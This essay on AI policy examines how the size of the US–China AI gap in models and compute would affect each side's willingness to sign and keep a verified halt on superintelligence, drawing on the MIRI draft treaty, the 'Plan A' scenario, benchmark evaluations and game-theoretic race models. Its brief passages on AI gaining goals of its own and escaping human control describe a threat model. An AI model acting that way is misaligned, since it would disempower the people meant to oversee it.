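# How the Size of the US–China AI Gap Affects Willingness to Accept a Halt

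## What would a halt stop, and why would the gap matter?

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every kind of intellectual work. Nobody has built it, but several of the largest AI companies say they intend to. Some researchers want governments to stop them until someone knows how to do it safely. Most of the strongest AI systems come from the United States and China, so a proposal to halt development usually depends on a deal between them. Under such a deal, the United States would give up the chance to extend its lead, and China would give up the chance to catch up.

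The main reason for wanting a halt is fear of losing control of AI. A training process, rather than a developer, sets the hundreds of billions of internal numbers that determine an AI system's behaviour, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will do in an unfamiliar situation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) argues that a superintelligence built this way could end up with goals of its own and permanently disempower humanity. It cites a 2023 survey of people who publish at the main AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

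The frontier is the set of most capable AI systems at a given time. Developers advance it with better methods and with compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power used to train and run AI. In a post on how to keep the United States ahead, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, called access to chips the most important ingredient. American companies develop the most capable chips, and the US government restricts their sale to China. The United States is therefore the leading state, the country whose AI is ahead, and China is the trailing state.

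A halt is a verified agreement to stop advancing the most capable systems, while existing and narrower ones may stay in use. Nobody reaches superintelligence for as long as the agreement holds. A slowdown only limits the speed of progress, so somebody still gets there, perhaps the country that was ahead to begin with.

A halt would not end the US–China rivalry over AI. In written testimony to the US House of Representatives, Beall (2025) said that America is in two races with China, one for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage and one for superintelligence. A halt is meant to stop the second. The first could continue for a long time with existing systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) in an interview that he expects AI frozen at its 2026 level would still transform the economy over 20 years about as much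 as the internet did. But the two races use the same chips and largely the same models, so any treaty has to separate permitted from prohibited work within the same industry.

Verification means the inspections, records and technical checks that show whether each side complies. Most verification plans start with chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are hard to hide in bulk. Scher and colleagues measure hardware in H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. They think data centres with 100,000 of these are easy to find and that intelligence agencies could probably find ones with 10,000. They are unsure about data centres with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

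### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. Their November 2025 draft is a complete treaty text with commentary. The United States and China would lead the treaty as the first members of an Executive Council that acts by consensus, so each would have a veto. Scher and colleagues want every other country to join eventually. Only members could own large numbers of AI chips, under supervision, which gives other countries a reason to join.

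The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can safely test whether an AI could do that, so the treaty instead limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which inspectors can count. Training runs above 10^24 operations are illegal. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need advance approval, including written consent from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Runs below 10^22 need no approval. A separate cap of 10^23 on further training of models that predate the treaty stops companies from making an old model much stronger.

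These limits are below the amount of computation used to train frontier models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and by one estimate between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by the middle of that year. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train a new one on the same scale.

Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move into a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. This threshold was chosen to fit the training limits. At half capacity, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24, so someone cheating on the largest permitted private cluster would need about two years to train one forbidden model.

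Limits on computing work would not be enough for long, because methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need approval. The draft therefore also bans research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on faster AI chips. It allows research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis. Companies may keep running existing models for customers, and factories may keep making chips if the chips go to monitored sites.

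Members who break the rules would face sanctions first. As a last resort, the others would be allowed to sabotage, seize or destroy the hardware. The halt would last until researchers have a record of solving alignment problems for several years, meaning they can get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The authors think this could take decades.

### Plan A

*AI 2040*, which the American nonprofit AI Futures Project released in July 2026 with the subtitle "Plan A", is a year-by-year story in which a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises the dated chapters. In 2029 the United States proposes the deal and China accepts. Owners of large data centres and chip factories declare what they have, each country sends inspectors to the other, and by the end of the year each is confident that the other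 hides no more than about 1% of its AI compute. All new training stops in the meantime, although companies keep serving customers with existing models. Development restarts in 2030, with almost all research open to view. In 2035, when AI equals or surpasses the top human experts in every field, the countries pause again. They spend the next years on alignment, with extensive help from those expert-level systems, and in 2040 they begin to move carefully towards superintelligence.

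Plan A is a short halt in 2029, then about five years of slowdown, then a second, longer halt when AI is at the level of human experts. Axios' *First look* (2026) quoted its authors' phrase, a "verified slowdown", while the news site Semafor described a temporary pause in frontier research. Each description fits different years of the plan.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post whose author wrote some of the scenario, gives two reasons not to adopt MIRI's proposal to simply stop. A treaty is more likely to collapse the longer it has to last, and hidden chips become more dangerous over time as better methods let each chip do more. It concludes that the parties should get what they need from the deal within a decade or two. Scher and colleagues argue instead that the agreement has to allow for a very long stop, because nobody knows how long alignment will take. A reader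 will lean towards Plan A if they expect treaties to fail quickly, and towards MIRI if they expect alignment to be slow and difficult.

The Plan A team recommends the scenario but considers it unlikely. The July interview by Rodriguez and Cox gave a 5 to 20% chance of something like it. By October, according to Hamamoto, five authors' estimates ranged from 3 to 15%, and they considered an outright race the most likely course, at 25 to 50%.

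### Two puzzles

The American and Chinese governments discussed AI at their 2026 summits but have not agreed to a halt. Scher and colleagues wrote that as of mid-2025 neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to accept one, and that better-informed leaders would be willing to. That may be so, but their account leaves out the AI gap, which puts the two countries in different positions.

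If superintelligence brings a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, the leading state may refuse to halt and give up its chance of winning. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty cedes the American lead, but argue that a race would be worse. That argument will persuade a government that expects to lose control of what it builds, but one that expects to keep control will see the treaty as giving up a valuable lead. Anthropic's post on staying ahead shows that some in the industry also want to keep that lead. The United States could not solve this problem by pausing alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that such a pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

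Plan A does not solve this puzzle. As Astral Codex Ten explains, Plan A assumes a wise American government and requires only the other countries to behave believably. It concentrates on making China's consent plausible. The United States signs because the story requires it, so the scenario is not evidence that a real president would sign.

China's position is harder to judge. A halt could fix the trailing state in second place, with foreign inspectors in its data centres to enforce this, and a government with any hope of catching up might refuse for that reason. But a government that expects to lose the race might be glad to see it end. Astral Codex Ten takes this view, arguing that China is behind and "an enforced tie would be in their favor". A treaty would produce a tie only if it let the trailing state draw level instead of freezing the ranking. The argument sounds sensible, but it is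 an American blogger's guess about Beijing.

### Signing and keeping

A government decides whether to sign a halt agreement by comparing it with what it expects to happen otherwise. Whether the agreement then survives depends on how much either side could gain by cheating, how soon the other would notice, and whether each government can make its own companies obey.

A government that wants a halt may be unable to deliver one. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that an alarmed American president does not command the whole country. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, courts hear the property claims, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. Two governments might also both be ready to keep a halt and still not sign it, because neither can check the other. Scher and colleagues expect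 each country to assume that the other has hidden chips, which is why so much of their draft concerns inspection.

Terms that make a halt easier to sign can make it harder to keep. The MIRI draft lets existing chips remain, which spares the industry and lets people use the AI they already have. But this increases the danger of breakout, in which one side secretly resumes forbidden development while the other keeps to the halt. The authors estimate that if the parties scrapped their chips and the factories that make them, a party that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the less disruptive terms anyway and are relying on inspectors to offset the added risk. Plan A has a similar weakness, since the world goes on building data centres during the deal. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if the deal broke down, the race could restart with ten or even a hundred times as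 much compute, so his team wants the new data centres destroyed if that happens.

The size of the gap affects both whether the US and China would sign a halt and whether they would comply with it, though not necessarily in the same direction. If they are level, they may find a halt fairly easy to sign, since neither can count on winning, but hard to keep, since a short secret sprint could put either one ahead. If the gap is wide, the leading state has less reason to sign. The trailing state would have to cheat for longer to overtake it, but a leading state that cheated would start much closer to superintelligence.

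## How large is the gap, and does it lie in models or in computing power?

In the second half of 2026, published estimates of the American lead ran from a couple of weeks to nine months. The shortest came in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce published *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. The longest came in November, when Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. The estimates differ mostly because people measure different things. The two countries are close on tests that most strong models now pass, further apart on harder ones, and much further apart in compute.

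### Months of delay

The model-quality gap is the difference in what the two countries' best models can do. Analysts usually state it as a lag, meaning how long ago the leading country's best model was as good as the trailing country's best model is now. Epoch AI, an American research group that tracks AI progress, calculates the lag from its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scores about 126, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI found that, by this index, every frontier model from 2023 to December 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. The lag ranged from four to 14 months.

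For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. The first American model to score higher in Epoch AI's data was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, so the lag is about five months. Epoch also finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and most of which are Chinese, have lagged closed models by an average of four months, or eight index points. But GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 also differ by about eight points, and OpenAI released them more than eight months apart, so four months seems to understate the lag.

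The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests and found a longer lag. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested up to then, and placed it about eight months behind. CAISI borrowed its method from exam scoring. Each model has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty δ, and the chance of a correct answer is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results from 35 models and 16 benchmarks. On the resulting scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. A 400-point lead means about ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 would solve roughly 93% of the tasks on which DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance.

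DeepSeek's own technical report gave a much more flattering picture. On the benchmarks that the company picked, V4 Pro was about level with American models only two months old. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, and its scores show how both impressions can arise:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100% | 97% |
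| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language, not public (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

Both models get nearly everything right on the mathematics exams, so those scores don't reveal a gap. It appears on hacking and on tests whose questions DeepSeek could hardly have practised.

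### Percentages

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found the performance gap "effectively closed". China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that the best American model was 2.7% ahead in March. The figure comes from a leaderboard where users compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. The leaderboard converts these votes into ratings, and the percentage is the difference between two ratings.

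That percentage is hard to interpret because the ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the percentage without changing the models. How often users prefer one model to the other is more informative. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*, in The Decoder, reports a similar ranking for web page design, where Kimi K3 scored 1,679 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 1,631, a lead of about 3%. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 48-point lead means that users prefer the leader's work about 57% of the time. A lead of 2.7% therefore reflects a real but modest preference among ordinary users, on work they are able to judge. A halt would concern abilities well beyond that, and CAISI's harder tests are a better guide to those.

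### Kimi K3 and the autumn of 2026

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, was the strongest evidence so far for near-parity. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had "reset the AI race overnight", after American leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a six- to 12-month lead. K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Moonshot left out hacking, biology and any serious mathematics.

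In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated that Kimi K3 lagged the US frontier by 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index and by 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary version of Epoch's index. Tests of AI agents and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Chinese companies have improved quickly on both. Epoch's method accounts for how hard each benchmark is. scaling01 prefers the Epoch figure and treats the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness. That preference seems right when the worry is superintelligence.

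The tests outside Moonshot's list support the longer figure. Kimi K3 solved about 39% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, far behind the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and the best American models got to step 28.5. The two institutes also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. On average, the best American models turned about 20 of them into full control of the target, while Kimi K3 turned none.

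The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed at least four months and probably six, and added that "the months are denser now". scaling01 reports that the length of the software tasks AI can handle doubles about every four months. At that pace, a leader five months ahead can handle tasks more than twice as long. The lag measured in months can therefore shrink while the difference in ability stays the same or grows.

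Bloomberg's research arm, Bloomberg Intelligence, estimated the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was about 3%, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash. China Daily, a state newspaper, also quoted Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who put China's lag at two to three months. In the same article, Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, admitted that Chinese models have weaknesses in difficult reasoning and tool use.

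SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from an American think tank, gives Epoch index scores of 163 for the American model Fable 5 and 158 for the Chinese model Kimi K3. The American frontier gained roughly a point a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so the five-point difference is a lag of about five months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies have all released stronger models since. In late 2026, Chinese models are probably four to eight months behind on broad tests, nearly equal in everyday use, and further behind in hacking.

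### Models that outsiders cannot test

These estimates compare public models, but American companies sometimes use their best models internally for months before releasing them. Anthropic's staff had access to its Mythos Preview model from 24 February 2026. The company announced it on 7 April for a restricted programme, and released a comparable public model, Fable 5, in early June. Comparisons of public models therefore left out the strongest American model for about three and a half months.

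Counting unreleased models can change the estimated gap a good deal. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum post from the spring, put the public gap at under two months, because Kimi K2.6 narrowly beat a two-month-old Anthropic model on the Artificial Analysis index. The post raised its estimate to about six months after allowing for Mythos, since Moonshot had probably released Kimi K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it. scaling01 suspects that American companies held back their most capable models over the summer because it was legally unclear whether they could release them, and thinks their longer safety testing may hide another month. A Chinese company could also keep a strong model secret, but having fewer chips would make it harder to build one.

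Even a published score for an unreleased model may not change the measured lag, which is usually counted from the date when the leader had the follower's present ability. Anything the leader has achieved since then is left out, so Mythos Preview could have scored twice as high without adding a day to Kimi K3's lag. scaling01 therefore also made a forward-looking estimate, projecting that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after its announcement, with a plausible range of roughly nine to 14 months. This estimate is less reliable than the backward-looking one because it depends on trends continuing. But a Chinese government that wants to know how far behind a halt would leave it needs something like the forward-looking estimate, and would have to calculate it without seeing the best American models.

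### Spending and chips

The compute gap, meaning the difference in the computing power that the two countries can use for AI, is much wider than the model-quality gap on every available measure. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. But that comparison exaggerates the national gap, because MiniMax and Zhipu are start-ups and China also has giants such as Alibaba, which plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a former US official who worked on AI policy towards China, compared the large cloud companies instead. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025) found that the American ones were investing seven times as much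 in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors.

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire wrote that China would produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as US firms this year. He gave no source for that figure. The closest thing to a source is his own December calculation for Nvidia and Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. It multiplied the power of each chip on the two companies' published roadmaps by an estimate of how many each company would make. Under his middle assumptions, Huawei would produce under 3% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

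Other estimates are similar. Feith, of the Hudson Institute, cites the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which expected Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, or 1 to 2% of the 6.89 million it expected for the United States. Epoch AI estimated 880,000 H100 equivalents for Huawei, just under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Epoch's Huawei figure includes chips made with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and a design that uses slower memory. If Huawei used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that leading AI chips need, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

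So 2% is a fair summary of Huawei's output, but a poor measure of the compute China can use. Chinese chipmakers together delivered 1.65 million AI processors in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*, and Epoch attributes about 800,000 to Huawei. The other companies' chips may be weaker, but they still add to China's supply. Chinese buyers also received about 2.2 million Nvidia cards that year. The best chip Nvidia could legally sell them then was the H20, which has less than a sixth of the H200's processing power, but in December 2025 the US government announced that it would allow H200 sales. In November 2026, Reuters reported, in a story listed by CFR, that a House committee had found that the government approved the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months. Chinese companies also rent American chips through cloud services,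 and smuggle some.

The spending ratios of seven or ten to one probably better reflect the compute Chinese developers have today. The 2% figure is a better guide to what they would add if the United States cut off every outside supply. McGuire wants such a cutoff and thinks tighter controls could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24.

### How a follower short of chips stays close

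With a tenth of the compute, China ought to be much further behind than it is. MIRI's draft treaty cites a threefold yearly gain from better methods. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's training compute, relying on better methods alone, would match a model about two years after the leader built it. Epoch puts the average lag at seven months, and in that time better methods would cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The remaining factor of roughly five must come from something else, unless the benchmarks overstate the Chinese models' abilities.

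Diffusion, the flow of methods and model outputs from the leading state to the trailing one, probably accounts for much of the trailing state's progress. Ideas spread quickly. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other companies built reasoning models within months, some using several times less training compute. But an idea still has to work in a new training run, which may take three months, and Epoch reports that MiniMax and Zhipu still spend far more on experiments than on their final runs. Leaders can also copy from followers, especially when followers publish their models.

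Distillation favours the follower more clearly. A developer sends a rival's model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The leader has paid for the experiments behind those answers, and the follower gets part of the benefit for the price of a subscription. Distillation does not take much data. Epoch says that about 4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

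Anthropic has accused four Chinese companies of doing this with fake accounts. The SCSP report puts the total at 44.8 million or more exchanges through about 49,000 accounts. Alibaba allegedly made the most, and DeepSeek only about 150,000. These allegations come from Anthropic alone, and it competes with the firms it accuses.

Epoch guesses that distillation lets a developer get close to frontier ability with several times less compute, but cannot make up for a tenfold shortage. Small distilled models lose much of the larger model's ability. Of the versions of Alibaba's Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the one with 32 billion parameters (the numbers set in training) scored 73% on a competition mathematics test, close to R1's 80%, while the one with 1.5 billion scored 29%. Distilled models also tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use. Most importantly, distillation only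 helps a developer catch up. To pass the leader, a developer has to find something new, which takes compute for experiments.

How much of China's position rests on distillation is disputed on both political and technical grounds. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique and treats the accusations as political. The SCSP report opposes the practice but acknowledges that benchmark data cannot separate home-grown progress from borrowed progress. Mowshowitz thought distillation from Claude clearly contributed to Kimi K3 but was "nothing close to the whole story" (*On Kimi K3*). That seems the most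 reasonable position on present evidence. If the committee is closer to the truth, American companies could widen the gap by keeping their best models to themselves.

### What each gap means for a halt

Suppose two states agree to halt. State A has training chips equivalent to a million H100s, and State B has the equivalent of 100,000. B's best model is five months behind A's. The numbers are invented, but the proportions are roughly those of the United States and China.

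The gap in model quality determines how good a model each state has on the day of the halt. B keeps a model about as good as the one A had five months earlier. Most users would hardly notice the difference, although A's hackers might. If the terms let B keep developing models until it catches up, the time it needs depends on the compute gap as well.

If a halt leaves existing models in use, the compute gap still affects daily life, because chips limit how many copies of a model can run at once. B has a model nearly as good as A's but can serve only a tenth as many people with it. In 2026, for example, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it lacked compute, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*, which summarises a South China Morning Post report.

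Suppose the agreement collapses and both states start a training run of 10^27 operations, twice Epoch's rough estimate for xAI's Grok 4. If each uses half its computing capacity, A finishes in about 11 days and B in about 16 weeks. That one run puts B more than three months further behind, not counting the experiments that only A can run. This would have been hard to predict from the five-month lag on the day of the halt.

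Without the halt, A's advantage would probably have grown. B was staying close partly by learning from models that A sold to the public, and A could stop selling the best ones. A could also put ten times as many copies of its AI to work on AI research as B could. Epoch thinks the gains from this are modest so far but could widen the gap in ability within a few years, even if the compute gap stays fixed.

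The two gaps therefore have conflicting implications for the negotiators. If the gap is measured by models, A would give up only a five-month lead by signing, and B has nearly caught up and may prefer to continue. If it is measured by compute, A expects to win and B should be glad of a tie. An American official who quotes the 2% figure and a Chinese official who quotes the 3% figure could both have the facts right and still disagree about which side is making the concession.

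A halt would freeze the gap in models but not the gap in computing power, because MIRI's draft agreement would let chip production continue. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, and is much less sure about what follows. The United States would probably keep its lead in compute through a five-year halt. But MIRI has in mind a halt lasting decades, and in that time China might build a chip industry to match, so the United States could lose that lead before the halt ended.

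## Would a state that expects to win agree to stop?

An American president who judges the race by compute will probably expect the United States to reach superintelligence first. How much he would give up by agreeing to a halt depends on the value of arriving first. At the extreme, it could bring a "decisive strategic advantage", a term that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made standard for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination.

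Bostrom thought that whether a lead grows into such an advantage depends largely on the speed of the takeoff, the passage from AI about as capable as a person to AI far beyond that. He found that the leader in earlier technology races was usually a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. He thought a project with a lead like that would probably finish alone if the takeoff lasted hours or days. If it lasted months or years, either one project or several might go through it, and if it lasted decades, several probably would. So the present American lead, about four to eight months on broad tests, could be decisive or nearly worthless, depending on how fast the takeoff is, which nobody has yet observed.

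### The beliefs behind a refusal

A government that refuses a halt in order to win this prize must believe four things: that superintelligence would bring dominance and its own companies would get there before the rival's; that the advantage would last; that the country would control it, rather than one company, a few officials or a foreign spy service; and that the AI would be safe to hold because it would go on obeying people. In September 2026 President Trump declared that whoever wins AI, wins, according to Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. That slogan expresses confidence in the prize and assumes the other beliefs. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a similar view as common among American policymakers and think tanks.

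The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), doubt that winning would let a country completely dominate the losers. Bauschard, a writer on education and debate, gives some reasons in the blog post *The Race to What?* (2026). To produce a fleet of drones, the country with the best model would still have to find the minerals, build the factories and train the engineers, and it may not be the best at any of that. This is a good objection to the idea that a lead on benchmarks turns into military power by itself. It is weaker for hacking, which needs no factories and is where tests found some of the widest gaps between American and Chinese models.

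The main reason to doubt that an advantage would last is that AI capabilities spread. If Chinese companies can match each American model within about seven months, the United States could make its advantage last only by doing something irreversible in that time, such as disabling China's AI programme or its weapons. The usual counterargument is that AI will soon do most AI research, so the leader will improve faster than the follower can copy.

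In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and argue that this makes a race extremely dangerous. A rival that wants to survive would have reason to attack before the leader finished, so even the leader might not gain the advantage. They also doubt that the country as a whole would hold it, since so much power in the hands of whoever ran the project could undermine liberal democracy. Bauschard cites a March 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort if it thought American companies were close.

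Both papers also dispute that the AI would be safe to hold, because a race leaves less time to make it safe. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that this remains true even if AI systems do most of the safety research, since they need time too. Bauschard finds a contradiction in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Bauschard writes that Amodei warns that AI could escape human control but, when he turns to China, assumes that the same systems will obey the states that build them.

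The two papers create a problem for advocates of racing. If superintelligence brings total dominance, a rival has strong reason to use force to prevent it, and if it doesn't, there is much less to win. The case for racing therefore depends on an advantage that is valuable enough to pursue but gradual enough that nobody starts a war over it. Superintelligence may bring that kind of advantage, but this is a narrower claim than the slogan.

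### The footrace

In early 2025 many Americans took the success of DeepSeek-R1 as a reason to race harder. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that it was a reason to cooperate. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is killed. A runner who starts at mile 9.5 against an opponent at mile 0 may as well run, because the opponent has almost no chance. Two runners who start at mile 0 should agree to cancel the race if they can. If they can't, each should run as fast as possible.

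Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning is worth 100 points to a country, losing is worth −300, and a halt, which leaves things as they are, is worth 0. A country whose chance of winning is *p* can then expect 100*p* − 300(1 − *p*) = 400*p* − 300 points from racing, which is above zero only if *p* is more than 75%. At even odds, racing is worth −100 to both countries, so both should want a halt. If the leading country has a 95% chance of winning, it expects +80 from racing and its rival expects −280, so it refuses a deal that its rival badly wants.

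The calculation so far assumes that the winner always controls the AI it builds. Now suppose there is some chance, *q*, that the winner loses control of it, in which case each country loses 1,000 points. The expected value of running is then (1 − *q*)(400*p* − 300) − 1,000*q*.

| Chance of winning | No risk of losing control | 5% risk | 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −100 | −145 | −190 |
| 75% | 0 | −50 | −100 |
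| 95% | +80 | +26 | −28 |
| 100% | +100 | +45 | −10 |

If the risk of losing control is 5%, the leader needs an 88% chance of winning for the race to be worth running. At 10%, even a country certain to win should cancel it. These thresholds depend on the numbers assumed, and the calculation leaves out the benefits a halt would delay, such as new medicines. But it explains why two American officials who agree about the size of the lead can disagree about a halt, if one puts the risk at 1% and the other at 10%.

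Suppose, in the same calculation, that the advantage from winning is short-lived, so a win adds only 20 points and a loss subtracts only 60. Racing is still worthwhile above a 75% chance of winning, so a leader who expects to win and ignores the risk of losing control will still race. But with a 95% chance of winning, the country now expects 16 points instead of 80, and a 1.6% risk of losing control is enough to make it stop, down from 7.4%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts about dominance will therefore have a considerable effect on a leader who already worries about losing control and little effect on one who feels safe.

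Goldstein and Salib want the two countries to replace the race with a joint AI laboratory that stays at the frontier, so that both get the most powerful systems at about the same time and neither can dominate the other. Their argument still bears on a halt, because a halt would also end the race. But a country willing to accept a halt for the sake of the balance of power might prefer joint development, because it would give up less.

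### Races with momentum

Goldstein and Salib also describe races with momentum, in which each step ahead is worth more than the last. Their advice does not apply to these races. AI may be one of them, because a more capable system could speed up the economy, the military and further AI research. In their illustration, a country whose AI is 5% better than its rival's gains an extra 5% of world output, and a country whose AI is 10% better gains an extra 20%.

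The first five points of lead are then worth 5, and the next five are worth 15. If a country must give up 8 to take each five-point step, one that is level with its rival loses 3 by taking a step, while one already five points ahead gains 7. So the leader should race harder the further ahead it gets. Goldstein and Salib do not discuss the trailing state, but the same arithmetic applies to it. If one country's gain is the other's loss, a follower that cuts its deficit from ten points to five saves 15, so it has as much reason to race as a leader five points ahead. Momentum therefore makes the leader less willing to agree to stop, but it doesn't make the follower stop trying to catch up.

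Goldstein and Salib treated momentum as a possibility when they published this in March 2025. By September 2026 Amodei thought something like it had begun, writing that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI had become better at building the next generation of AI. Epoch AI judged the gains from this to be modest so far. If Amodei is right, the exception probably describes the United States better than the footrace does. But he also gives this development as a reason to slow down, since it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. In the calculation above, momentum raises both the value of winning and the risk of losing control.

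Even without momentum, it is hard to say where on the course the two countries are. Suppose that superintelligence is two years away for American companies and that Chinese companies are six months behind. China then has two and a half years of work to do in two years, so it has to move 25% faster to catch up. The runner at mile 0, by comparison, has to move 20 times faster. On model quality alone, the United States looks much more like a runner near the starting line than one near the finish. On compute it looks much stronger, so one American official could sincerely put the chance of winning at 60% and another at 95%. With the invented numbers, the first should want to cancel the race, and the second should want to only if the risk of losing control is above about 7%.

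### What American officials say

US House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium on AI on 15 September 2026, telling reporters that under one "we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). Two days earlier, he had said in a television interview that China would overtake the United States if the government began to regulate AI (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026).

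Johnson seems to have had in mind a moratorium that binds only Americans. The US would not necessarily lose its edge if China stopped too. He also said that companies should slow down if they want to, but the US would lose its edge just as surely through a voluntary slowdown as through a compulsory one. He expected Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to "make commitments to one another", which leaves some room for a deal, but he rejected a transnational agency to regulate AI. Plan A would avoid that objection because each country would send its own inspectors to the other.

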